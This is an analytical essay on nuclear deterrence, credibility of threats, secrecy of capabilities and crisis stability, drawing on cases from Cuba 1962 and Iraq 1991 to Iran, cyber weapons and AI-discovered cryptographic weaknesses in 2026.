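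Suppose a nuclear threat cuts the chance of a chemical attack from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance that the president would answer such an attack with nuclear weapons from 5% to 50%. The chance of nuclear use then rises from 1% to 5%. To keep it at 1%, the threat would have to cut the chance of a chemical attack to 2%.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Sagan's main evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that grave issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, which the Soviets had already decided to do. When the United States found the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He thought his warning left him little choice but to respond. Snyder and Borghard found that voters rarely punish an empty threat, which suggests that presidents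 could back down more easily than they think. But a president who expects to be punished for backing down may still act to avoid it.

In January 1991, the United States was preparing to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait and feared that Iraq would use chemical or biological weapons. President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response". His secretary of state, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister and, by his own account, deliberately left the impression that the response could be nuclear, a policy he later called "calculated ambiguity". Bush had already privately ruled out a nuclear response. According to the Acronym Institute, which publishes on disarmament, the Defense Department was apparently never told of his decision.

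Iraq used neither kind of weapon, and its head of military intelligence later said that its leaders had been certain of nuclear retaliation. Sagan gives reasons to doubt this account, which made Iraq look like the victim of a nuclear threat and sounded better at home than admitting that Saddam feared for his own position. Bush's letter had also warned against terrorism and destroying Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraq did both. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013) uses captured Iraqi records to test several explanations and concludes that American and Israeli deterrence did little to keep Iraq from using such weapons against Israel.

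Baker had also made a clearer threat, with an assurance built into it. He said that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the coalition would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. This implied that Saddam could otherwise lose Kuwait and stay in power, as he did. The assurance was far from perfect, since the United States bombed command posts where it thought he might be. Before the 2003 invasion, Washington offered hardly any assurance. Jervis, whom Cebul and colleagues quote, pointed out at the time that it would not promise to leave Saddam in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons.

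Deliberate ambiguity seems to offer a way out of the commitment trap. A president who never says what the response will be has no specific promise to keep, and the enemy must still allow for the worst. Bush and his national security adviser wrote that they had seen no point in undermining whatever deterrence the uncertainty provided. Schelling thought that vagueness about what is forbidden could tempt a rival to test a commitment in small steps, much as a child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank and put his feet in. He thought it could also discourage such tests, if the country is known to react sometimes when it doesn't have to.

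Sagan replied that a vague threat deters only if the enemy thinks the president would feel bound by it. Officials also find it hard to stay vague. In 1998 the head of US Strategic Command told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" in response to attacks by rogue states with weapons of mass destruction, which went beyond official policy. Memoirs have also revealed that the hints of 1991 were a bluff, so a future president may need to be more explicit to convince anyone. Sagan instead proposed a plain threat of devastating conventional retaliation, and accepted that it would deter somewhat less.

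A threat that is vague about the forbidden act weakens the assurance that the target will be safe if it complies. Vagueness about the punishment need not weaken that assurance, as long as the target knows how to avoid being punished. In November 1998 an unnamed American official said the United States would "obliterate Iraq" if Saddam "tries to use" weapons of mass destruction. That wording allowed for an American attack before he had used any, so Iraq could not be sure that holding back would keep it safe.

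Fear of a nuclear first strike can also make an accident more likely. Saddam said in 1990 that his commanders had orders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city, even if they heard nothing from Baghdad. United Nations inspectors later found evidence consistent with a special missile unit having had some authority of this kind during the war. On 28 January 1991 American bombs set off an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. An Iraqi missile commander could have mistaken the explosion for a nuclear attack and fired chemical weapons at Israel.

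### Iran

In 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, Iran's leaders scaled back their nuclear weapons work, although nobody had tried to assure them that they would be spared if they did. Pauly treats this as a partial concession, because some of the work continued in forms that were easier to deny, but it suggests that a severe enough threat can achieve something by itself. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and tighter inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Pauly credits American efforts to separate the nuclear dispute from those over Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and argues that Iran agreed to negotiate only once the threat of an Israeli attack had receded. More conventional explanations stress the election of new presidents in Iran and the United States and the rewards in the deal.

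The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018. In August 2023 it agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran released them but had not yet been able to spend any of the money when Hamas, which it supports, attacked Israel. Washington then had the funds frozen again.

The Trump administration opened new nuclear talks with Iran in April 2025 while threatening to bomb the country if the talks failed. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. A ceasefire took hold two days later. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began another war against Iran.

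Perhaps Iran's leaders doubted the American threat or thought they could bear the damage, in which case *p* or *D* was too low and more pressure might have worked. An explanation closer to Pauly's is that *q* was too high. Washington had already abandoned one agreement, and Israel, which took no part in the talks, might have attacked no matter what Iran conceded. Or the demand may have been the obstacle, since the United States came to insist that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, which the 2015 deal had not required. If Iran would have lost 80 points by stopping and 100 from an attack, then even with *q* at only 0.1, *p* would have had to exceed 0.9 for complying to be the better choice. The talks may also have been partly cover for an attack, in which case Iran had no real offer to accept.

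The bombing in June 2025 proved that the threat was real, but not that Iran's leaders had believed it, and historians have no captured recordings of their discussions as they do for Iraq. The bombing did not strictly break an assurance, because Iran was still negotiating and had not accepted the American terms. Doubt about American threats does not easily explain the second war, since Iran had little reason to doubt them after June. The attack during negotiations had also given Iran less reason to think that an agreement would protect it, so *q* probably rose along with *p*. But someone who thinks the pressure was too light could answer that Iran had survived the first attack and expected to survive another.

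## Whether to reveal or conceal a capability

Iran's leaders knew roughly what American bombers could do, so they could weigh the threat. But some capabilities only work while a rival doesn't know about them or doesn't understand them. A state that reveals one may deter an attack, which a secret capability can't help to do, but it also gives the rival a chance to find a countermeasure, which would make the capability less useful in a war.

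Brendan Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that a long peacetime rivalry can give states a reason to reveal such capabilities, though scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to do so. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if the rival may be unable to counter it and if another capability could do the same job, since the state then loses less if the rival neutralises the first.

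Suppose a state would lose 100 points in a war, or 60 if its secret capability works. The chance of war is 10% if the state keeps the capability secret and 7% if it reveals it. If it keeps the secret, its expected loss is 6 points. If it reveals the capability, its expected loss is 4.2 points if the capability still works and 7 if the rival counters it. With an 80% chance of a countermeasure, the expected loss from revealing it is 6.44 points, so the state should keep the secret. But if the state also has a 50% chance of replacing a countered capability, that loss falls to 5.32 points and revealing is better.

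American anti-submarine warfare is one of Green and Long's Cold War cases. The Soviet Union relied on missile submarines to survive a first strike, and the US Navy had become good at finding them. The navy kept its methods secret but was increasingly open about its intentions, which were threatening rather than reassuring. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". The navy could track them with seabed microphones, aircraft and its own submarines, so it did not depend on one method, and the Soviet Union would need years to build quieter boats. But Soviet leaders had already learned a good deal from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for them from the late 1960s, so it is hard to say how much the public statements added.

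The United States was much more secretive about Canopy Wing, a programme to disrupt Soviet military communications in a war. It exploited particular weaknesses that the Soviet side could repair. In the 1980s James Hall, an American soldier spying for East Germany, sold documents about it, and the Soviet Union and East Germany began work on countermeasures.

It also helps if a state can show a capability without explaining how it works. When the US Air Force unveiled the B-2 stealth bomber in November 1988, it kept the guests at a distance and let them see the aircraft only from the front. Soviet officers could learn from the display that their radar might be inadequate, but not how to improve it. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveilings of the B-2 and the F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft, among the successes of this approach against the Soviet Union. This control is rarely complete.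 Journalists from an aviation magazine flew over the ceremony in a light aircraft and photographed the parts of the B-2 that the guests couldn't see.

Revealing a technology may also encourage others to build it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this danger in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. After Hiroshima, physicists knew that an atomic bomb would work, no matter what the United States kept secret about its design.

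### Why cyber threats stay vague

A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw in the target's software or equipment. If the attacker describes the flaw, the target can repair it, but if the attacker claims only to have impressive capabilities, a state with none could say the same. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, contrast this with nuclear weapons, which states can mostly advertise without making them useless. In their view, states do better to use cyber operations than to threaten them, while nuclear weapons are more useful as threats.

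Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, worked as long as Iranian engineers couldn't tell why their machines kept failing. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and within months Microsoft had fixed the previously unknown Windows flaws it used. By then people knew that such an attack was possible, but Stuxnet itself had lost most of its value.

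Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about cyber operations against the systems that control nuclear weapons. Suppose a state has secretly found a way to stop most of a rival's missiles from launching. It expects to win a confrontation, so it stands firm. The rival still trusts its missiles and stands firm too. The first state could correct the rival's mistake by revealing its capability, but the rival would then repair the flaw. Secrecy leaves the two governments with incompatible beliefs about who is stronger, and either may be wrong, because the attacker can't be sure that its method will still work when it is needed.

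*Hacking Nuclear Stability* found signs of this danger in wargames and attributed the greater risk to overconfidence. Players who had a way into the enemy's systems were drawn towards more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces.

As one remedy, an article in War on the Rocks proposes selectively revealing individual cyber tools. Revealing a tool means losing it, and that loss is a sunk cost. A state with twenty tools can give one up more easily than a state with only one, so the sacrifice is some evidence of a larger stock, though the rival can't count what remains. The proposal also applies Green and Long's point about duplication.

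Even a convincing demonstration of a cyber capability might not achieve much. In wargames described in another War on the Rocks article, cyber threats did less than nuclear threats to make players change course. The article attributes the difference to how players regarded cyber punishment, not to doubts about whether the threatener could inflict it. If that is right, cyber threats would still be fairly weak even if states made them less vague.

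### Perimeter

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* also found that players who knew their own nuclear command systems were vulnerable tended to delegate launch authority or automate it. The Soviet Union had done something similar with Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system that went on duty in 1985. Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis. If officers in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leadership, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the officers could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to any surviving nuclear missiles. The designers considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the chain.

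The Soviet government told no outsiders about Perimeter. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins its discussion of secret capabilities and deterrence with Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it when an American bomber gets through. The secret capability in the earlier example reduced the damage the state would suffer in a war. Perimeter would do little of that, because destroying American cities would not bring back Soviet ones. Its value as a deterrent depended almost entirely on American leaders knowing about it. They had some reason to want to know, since American war plans in the early 1980s put growing emphasis on attacking Soviet leaders and command posts, and Perimeter made such an attack less likely to prevent retaliation.

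Secrecy may still have made sense. American planners who knew about the command rockets could have targeted them or tried to jam their broadcasts. Announcing the system would also have meant admitting that Soviet leaders feared being killed before they could respond. And Perimeter had one use that didn't depend on Americans knowing about it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later argued that it took pressure off the leadership. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar can wait for confirmation if retaliation will follow anyway. On his account, the system encouraged restraint in Moscow, but because it was secret, it could not reassure Americans.

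The American analyst Bruce Blair described Perimeter publicly in 1993, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still operating. Russian politicians have since used the system as a threat. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it by its nickname, the "Dead Hand", in the remarks that prompted Trump's submarine announcement.

### Mythos Preview and HAWK

When an AI company finds a flaw in software or encryption, it usually wants somebody to develop a countermeasure. Publicity would ruin a secret weapon, but in this case it lets defenders learn what to repair. Attackers can read the same announcement, however, and some will act on it faster than the defenders do.

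In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Anthropic had shown that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities without human help, as *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* recounts. Rivals learned that such a model was possible, though not how to build it, and ordinary customers learned that Anthropic had a better model than any it would sell them. Other defenders learned mainly that they had reason to worry, since they could not use the model to search their own systems for flaws as the selected organisations could.

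Withholding the model was a reasonable precaution, but the same decision also gave Anthropic power over who got protection first. It doesn't show that Anthropic gave up much, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it. On 1 September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing and governments that their models were safe. A restricted release can help persuade both. Outsiders who use the model can confirm that it is powerful, but they learn little about why the company restricted it.

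Anthropic was much more open about HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. On 28 July it published an attack found by Mythos Preview that seriously weakened HAWK, along with an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the HAWK work took about 60 hours and $100,000, and people contributed more project management and checking than cryptographic expertise. PostQuantum.com reported in September that HAWK's designers had withdrawn it on 29 July.

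Publication was an easy choice here. Neither attack affected any system in use, so attackers gained little, and defenders could drop a weak design before anyone depended on it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presented the result as evidence of AI's promise, even though some of the university's researchers had helped to design HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its older encryption. But rivals did gain valuable knowledge of how little money and expertise such a discovery now required.

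The HAWK attack was also easy to prove. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. Experts have to check subtler results, such as the one on AES. A company could prove a signature attack without handing over the code, by letting a sceptic choose a message and then forging a signature on it. Such an attack is more like a stealth bomber than an ordinary software flaw, because its owner can demonstrate it and keep the method secret.

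### The cryptography statement

On 28 November, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the mathematician John Cook (2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were hiding cryptographic results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to suspect that they had no such breakthroughs. Four days later, American officials announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting encryption in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter since the summer. Evidently, well-informed outsiders can't infer much from a company's silence.

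The announcement was confusing. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that helps to protect civilian infrastructure (CISA) jointly said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses mathematics meant to resist quantum computers. In that release, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat".

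Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the findings to the government and restricted access to them. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used encryption, and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

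Defenders therefore learned what to adopt but not which of their systems was weakest. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the vagueness caused panic and could lead to a rushed upgrade that costs more and takes important systems down. The vagueness also protected the secret less well than the companies might have hoped. The NSA had published a list of methods that operators should remove. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda used this list to infer which kind of encryption the discovery might affect, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

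Customers also got a mixed message from the companies, which told them that there was no immediate danger but that their own migration, once several years away, had become urgent. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the government's announcement.

The most useful news for rivals may have been that the weaknesses exist. Suppose an intelligence service values a working attack at 100 points and the effort of searching for one at 20. If it puts its chance of success at 10%, it won't search. Once it hears that two companies have succeeded, it may raise its estimate to 40%, which makes the search worthwhile. The attack loses value as people change their encryption, and once it is worth less than 50 points, a 40% chance no longer justifies the search. Announcing a weakness is therefore safest when defenders can move faster than rivals can search.

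The NSA reportedly wanted to restrict the research as well. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at its request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at significant findings. VandeHei was less certain that every company had paused, and the joint statement of 5 December mentions no pause. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA was disputing the accounts of its request.

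Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, agreed that discoveries that threaten systems in use need to be kept secret, but opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption because it has survived open attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though this doesn't weaken the reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article approvingly in their statement, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast released the next day that the government was right to make decisions about such research.

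Much of this disagreement depends on whether a rival would discover the attack itself or steal it. If it would discover the attack itself, an American pause only delays the defenders. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third group could do so too. But VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a pause leaves less to steal. A pause doesn't protect what the companies have already found, so they would still need tighter security. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

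The companies' withholding is hard to read as a sign of restraint, because an organisation that wanted prestige, or wanted to keep an attack for its own use, would also announce a discovery and refuse to explain it. A company that pauses sacrifices more, since it gives up discoveries and perhaps a lead over competitors. But if the companies paused because an intelligence agency asked them to, the pause is better evidence of the government's influence than of their own caution. Rivals also can't check that the companies paused.

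The NSA's position is even more ambiguous, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A first look at every discovery would help it do both. Urging people to replace weak encryption is some evidence that it put defence first, since an agency that wanted to exploit the flaw would prefer everyone to keep using the weak encryption. A foreign government might reply that the flaw would have become public anyway, so the NSA gave up little by warning people. New encryption also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, so anyone with those recordings and a working attack could still read them after the whole internet had switched.

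## How signals raise the risk of war

Secrecy can draw two governments into a confrontation that each expects to win. Signals that everyone can see, such as a nuclear alert, may also start a war in two ways. A government may let a crisis become dangerous to make its rival back down, and then lose control of it. Or its preparations may convince the rival that an attack is coming and that it should strike first.

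### The threat that leaves something to chance

In the port example, no government could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war, because the war would do it far more harm than losing the port. Schelling (1980) proposed threatening a risk of war instead. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The hitchhiker won't believe a threat to crash on purpose, but the driver can hold the accelerator to the floor until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Both might die in the meantime, and neither knows exactly how likely that is. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to skid at 60, the driver would have no usable threat, because no speed would put them in moderate danger.

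Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one doesn't completely control, and called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a government says only that it *may* retaliate, it still controls the decision, and its rival will expect it to hold back because retaliating would be suicidal. The danger therefore has to come from something the government can't rule out, such as a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstood order. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope rather than a cliff edge. Two climbers roped together can frighten each other by going further down it, but neither knows how slippery the next step is.

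As in the port example, a state should hold on only while the risk of disaster is below a limit. If winning is worth *V* points to the state and disaster would lose it *L*, that limit is *V*/(*V* + *L*), which is 1% when *V* is 10 and *L* is 990. If the rival's limit is 2%, then at a shared risk of 1.5% the state should give way and the rival should not. The rival would gain nothing by creating a larger risk. Schelling advised threateners to use the smallest risk that works, because a threat can fail, and disaster can happen before the other side has time to comply.

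Crises seldom end after one such test. Five rounds, each with a 1% risk of disaster, carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A state that knew at the start that it would face five rounds should give way at once, since it would lose 39 points on average by staying. But it may go through all five if it keeps expecting the rival to yield after just one more, because the dangers it has already survived no longer count. Surviving them is also little evidence that the next round is safe, and Schelling compared it to surviving a game of Russian roulette.

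The idea still appeals to strategists. In August 2026 an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommended it as a way to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. But a government following this advice has to keep a risk it can't measure between two limits it can only guess.

### How leaders respond to danger

Pauly and McDermott (2023) argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that a nuclear war doesn't start by itself, as disasters seem to in Schelling's examples. Unless a state has built a fully automatic system, somebody must decide to launch, and even after an accidental nuclear explosion a leader could choose not to retaliate. Pauly and McDermott would add ledges to Schelling's image of a slope, so that a climber who slips lands on the next ledge down and can still climb back. They think much of the danger comes from how people react to the slip. Leaders may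 lose control of themselves or of subordinates who can fire without permission. Leaders may also unknowingly cross a line that the enemy cares about.

Anger makes people take more risks and feel surer of winning, while fear makes them pessimistic and cautious. A threat that humiliates a leader may therefore raise *V*, the value the leader places on not giving way. If *V* rises from 10 to 100 points, the risk the leader will tolerate rises from 1% to about 9%, so a threat meant to frighten the leader has made retreat less likely. Leaders also tend to overestimate how much they control events and how united their opponents are. One government may know that its aircraft crossed a border by mistake, while the other sees a deliberate move by a disciplined enemy.

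Governments sometimes use emotion as a signal. During the crisis of October 1973, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told Kissinger that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops". Kissinger had no sure way to tell whether the anger was real or a bargaining move.

Pauly and McDermott support their argument with historical episodes and psychological research, much of it on people with no experience of governing. They don't measure how often emotion has changed a nuclear decision. Fear makes people careful, so leaders' emotions could also make some crises safer than Schelling's model implies.

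### The fear of being struck first

A war can also start because each side thinks the other is about to attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen between two rational opponents. His example was a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot in case the other is about to.

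Suppose a state loses *F* points if it strikes first and *S* if its rival does. If it puts the chance of a rival attack at *p*, it expects to lose *pS* by waiting, so it does better to strike when *p* is above *F*/*S*. If *S* is 100 and *F* is 60, this threshold is 0.6. If new missiles let the state destroy most of its rival's forces on the ground, *F* might fall to 20 and the threshold to 0.2. A larger first-strike advantage therefore makes a state readier to attack on weak evidence, even if it doesn't want war.

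The risks in the brinkmanship example, 1% or 2%, are far below either threshold. Signals become dangerous when a rival takes one for the last preparations before an attack, and its estimate of the chance of attack jumps from a few per cent to 30%. The rival would wait if its threshold were 60%, but would strike if it were 20%. This assumes that striking first is equally bad for the rival whether or not the other side was going to attack. If starting an unnecessary war would be worse than pre-empting a real attack, the threshold is higher.

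Schelling found that the fears of two calm, well-informed opponents do not feed on each other without limit. Suppose each side would strike first only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 20%, and each knows there is a 10% chance that the other will attack by mistake. Neither has enough reason to strike, and since both know this, neither has reason to fear a deliberate attack as well. But if one side's chance of attacking by mistake rises above 20%, the other should attack at once, and the first, expecting this, should try to attack too.

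Fear builds up gradually only if people shoot from nervousness, without working out whether they should. For example, if each side's chance of attacking were 5% plus half of the other side's chance, both would settle at 10%. If they were more nervous and added four-fifths instead of half, both would settle at 25%. Schelling's own reasoning therefore brings in the emotions that Pauly and McDermott say he neglected.

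### Accidents in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis offers a test of both dangers, because historians now know of several things that went wrong while American forces were on alert to deter a Soviet response to the blockade. Scott Sagan collected many of them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

On 25 October a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off alarms at neighbouring bases. The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age* reports that somebody had wired the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin incorrectly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots assumed that war had begun, and a car raced down the tarmac to stop them.

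Sagan, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), describes an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that was ready for a test launch when the alert began. Crews fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles at the base and still fired the test missile on 26 October. Two days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* explains that they were running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. Accounts of such incidents differ in detail, and where they do, Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* follows Sagan's version.

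At about noon, Washington time, on 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive (2008) reconstructs the flight from maps and records that the journalist Michael Dobbs found. The pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had been collecting air samples near the North Pole to monitor Soviet nuclear tests when the northern lights prevented him from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters chased him, and the United States sent up two nuclear-armed interceptors to escort him home. The Air Force could follow the chase by listening to Soviet air defences, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not hear that the plane was missing until 1.41 p.m. The next day Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

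The same night, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2022), its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up to searchlights, low-flying planes and cannon fire. He concluded that war had started and called for an urgent dive and the preparation of the torpedo. While a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

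Parts of this story rest on weak evidence. Arkhipov was the only witness to speak publicly about what happened on the conning tower, but he described only the American actions, not the order or his part in stopping it. The men who confirmed the order were elsewhere on the submarine or on another one. The commanders' report of December 1962 leaves the incident out, and Russia has not declassified its records of the mission. In Arms Control Wonk's version, three officers voted and Arkhipov cast a veto, but the National Security Archive's account includes no vote.

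These episodes expose a flaw in brinkmanship. A danger can put pressure on a rival only if the rival knows about it. Khrushchev knew about the U-2, and his complaint fits the view that fear of losing control helped persuade him to settle. But he did not know about the bear in Minnesota and Kennedy did not know about the torpedo, so those dangers could not influence their decisions. The leaders were bargaining over the risks they knew about while running larger ones. With *V* at 10 and *L* at 990, a state that thinks it is taking a 1% risk expects to break even. If the true risk is 3%, it loses 20 points on average.

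Still, people caught every one of these errors. Pauly and McDermott's ledges seem to have been real, although on B-59 the person on the ledge was a submarine captain, not a head of government. Nobody can estimate the probability of war from this list, because it would look much the same whether the safeguards were good or everyone was lucky.

The evidence that either government nearly chose a first strike is thinner. Khrushchev wrote of a fateful step, but he sent fighters after the U-2 and did not launch missiles. Savitsky thought the war had already begun, so his estimate of *p* was close to 1 and no realistic threshold would have stopped him. He needed someone to correct his mistake before he acted.

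### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 may have caused a similar misreading. Headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tensions were already high that autumn. On 26 September, the Soviet early-warning system had reported several incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and did not pass the warning on, according to The Conversation.

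In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the White House, concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive spent 12 years getting the secret review released, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that the review found Soviet forces had suspended flights and had raised their readiness until the exercise ended. The review also gave weight to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, who reported in early 1984 that Soviet officials had been afraid.

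Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes this account. Miles found that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly and that Project RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time. Many retellings blame this Soviet intelligence programme, which was meant to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. The CIA played down the danger in 1984, and an official history published by the National Security Archive notes that American intelligence reports from the time reached varied conclusions, which changed over the years. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, introduces Miles's argument by noting that many famous Cold War anecdotes are false, such as the one about Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

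The National Security Archive (2013) identified at least four new elements in NATO's 1983 exercise. Soviet analysts who noticed them could reasonably have wondered why NATO had changed its practice. This weakens the argument that the scare can be dismissed because NATO held such exercises routinely.

Miles and the 1990 review rely on different evidence. American intelligence could detect grounded aircraft and higher readiness, but not what Soviet leaders believed, and a prudent general might take such precautions during a rival's exercise without expecting war. Warsaw Pact officers were better placed to say how the exercise looked from the East, although their calm doesn't rule out alarm in the Kremlin. There is therefore stronger evidence that Soviet forces took unusual precautions than that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a first strike. In the terms used above, the precautions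 suggest that *p* was above zero, but not that it was close to *F*/*S*.

American officials also had trouble reading Soviet intentions. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots learned of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond. Raising the American alert could have confirmed whatever fears Moscow had, but not responding would have been disastrous if the Soviet Union had been preparing to attack, and he could not be certain that it wasn't. President Reagan considered that Soviet leaders might honestly see the United States as a threat only after this possible war scare. He concluded that "maybe they are scared of us", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, and wanted to meet Soviet leaders face to face to explore the idea.

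### What makes a crisis safer

Crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, depends partly on confidence. In the late 1980s, Hermann pointed out in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* that a balance that looks safe in peacetime may not survive a crisis. Leaders may suddenly learn that key units are out of service or that their war plans don't suit the situation, just as the other side's precautions begin to look like preparations for war.

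Forces that can survive an attack raise the threshold *F*/*S* the most. A state whose own forces would survive loses less if it is struck first, so *S* falls. If its rival's forces would survive, striking first no longer spares it from retaliation, so *F* rises. With *S* at 100, raising *F* from 20 to 90 moves the threshold from 0.2 to 0.9. Each side therefore benefits when the other is hard to disarm. Schelling concluded that a state might benefit from visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or even from paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compared the two states to business partners who don't trust each other and keep two padlocks on their vault, so that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

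The same reasoning applies to the headquarters and radio links that control the weapons. Hermann thought the INF Treaty had helped because the American Pershing II missiles it removed from West Germany could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. It is better to make such changes before a crisis, since scattering bombers during one protects them but also looks threatening.

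Leaders also need time to find out what is happening. In 2018 the US Congress ordered a study of how to give the president more of it. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, recommended earlier warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and communications that could survive an attack. They rejected giving up the ability to launch quickly, though they accepted that haste makes mistakes more likely. In their view, a president might need it to answer a limited strike, to use weapons before losing them, or to destroy an enemy's weapons before they could be fired. Better-protected weapons would reduce the need to fire before losing them. The ability to destroy an enemy's weapons quickly is harder to justify on grounds of stability, because it gives the enemy a reason to fire early.

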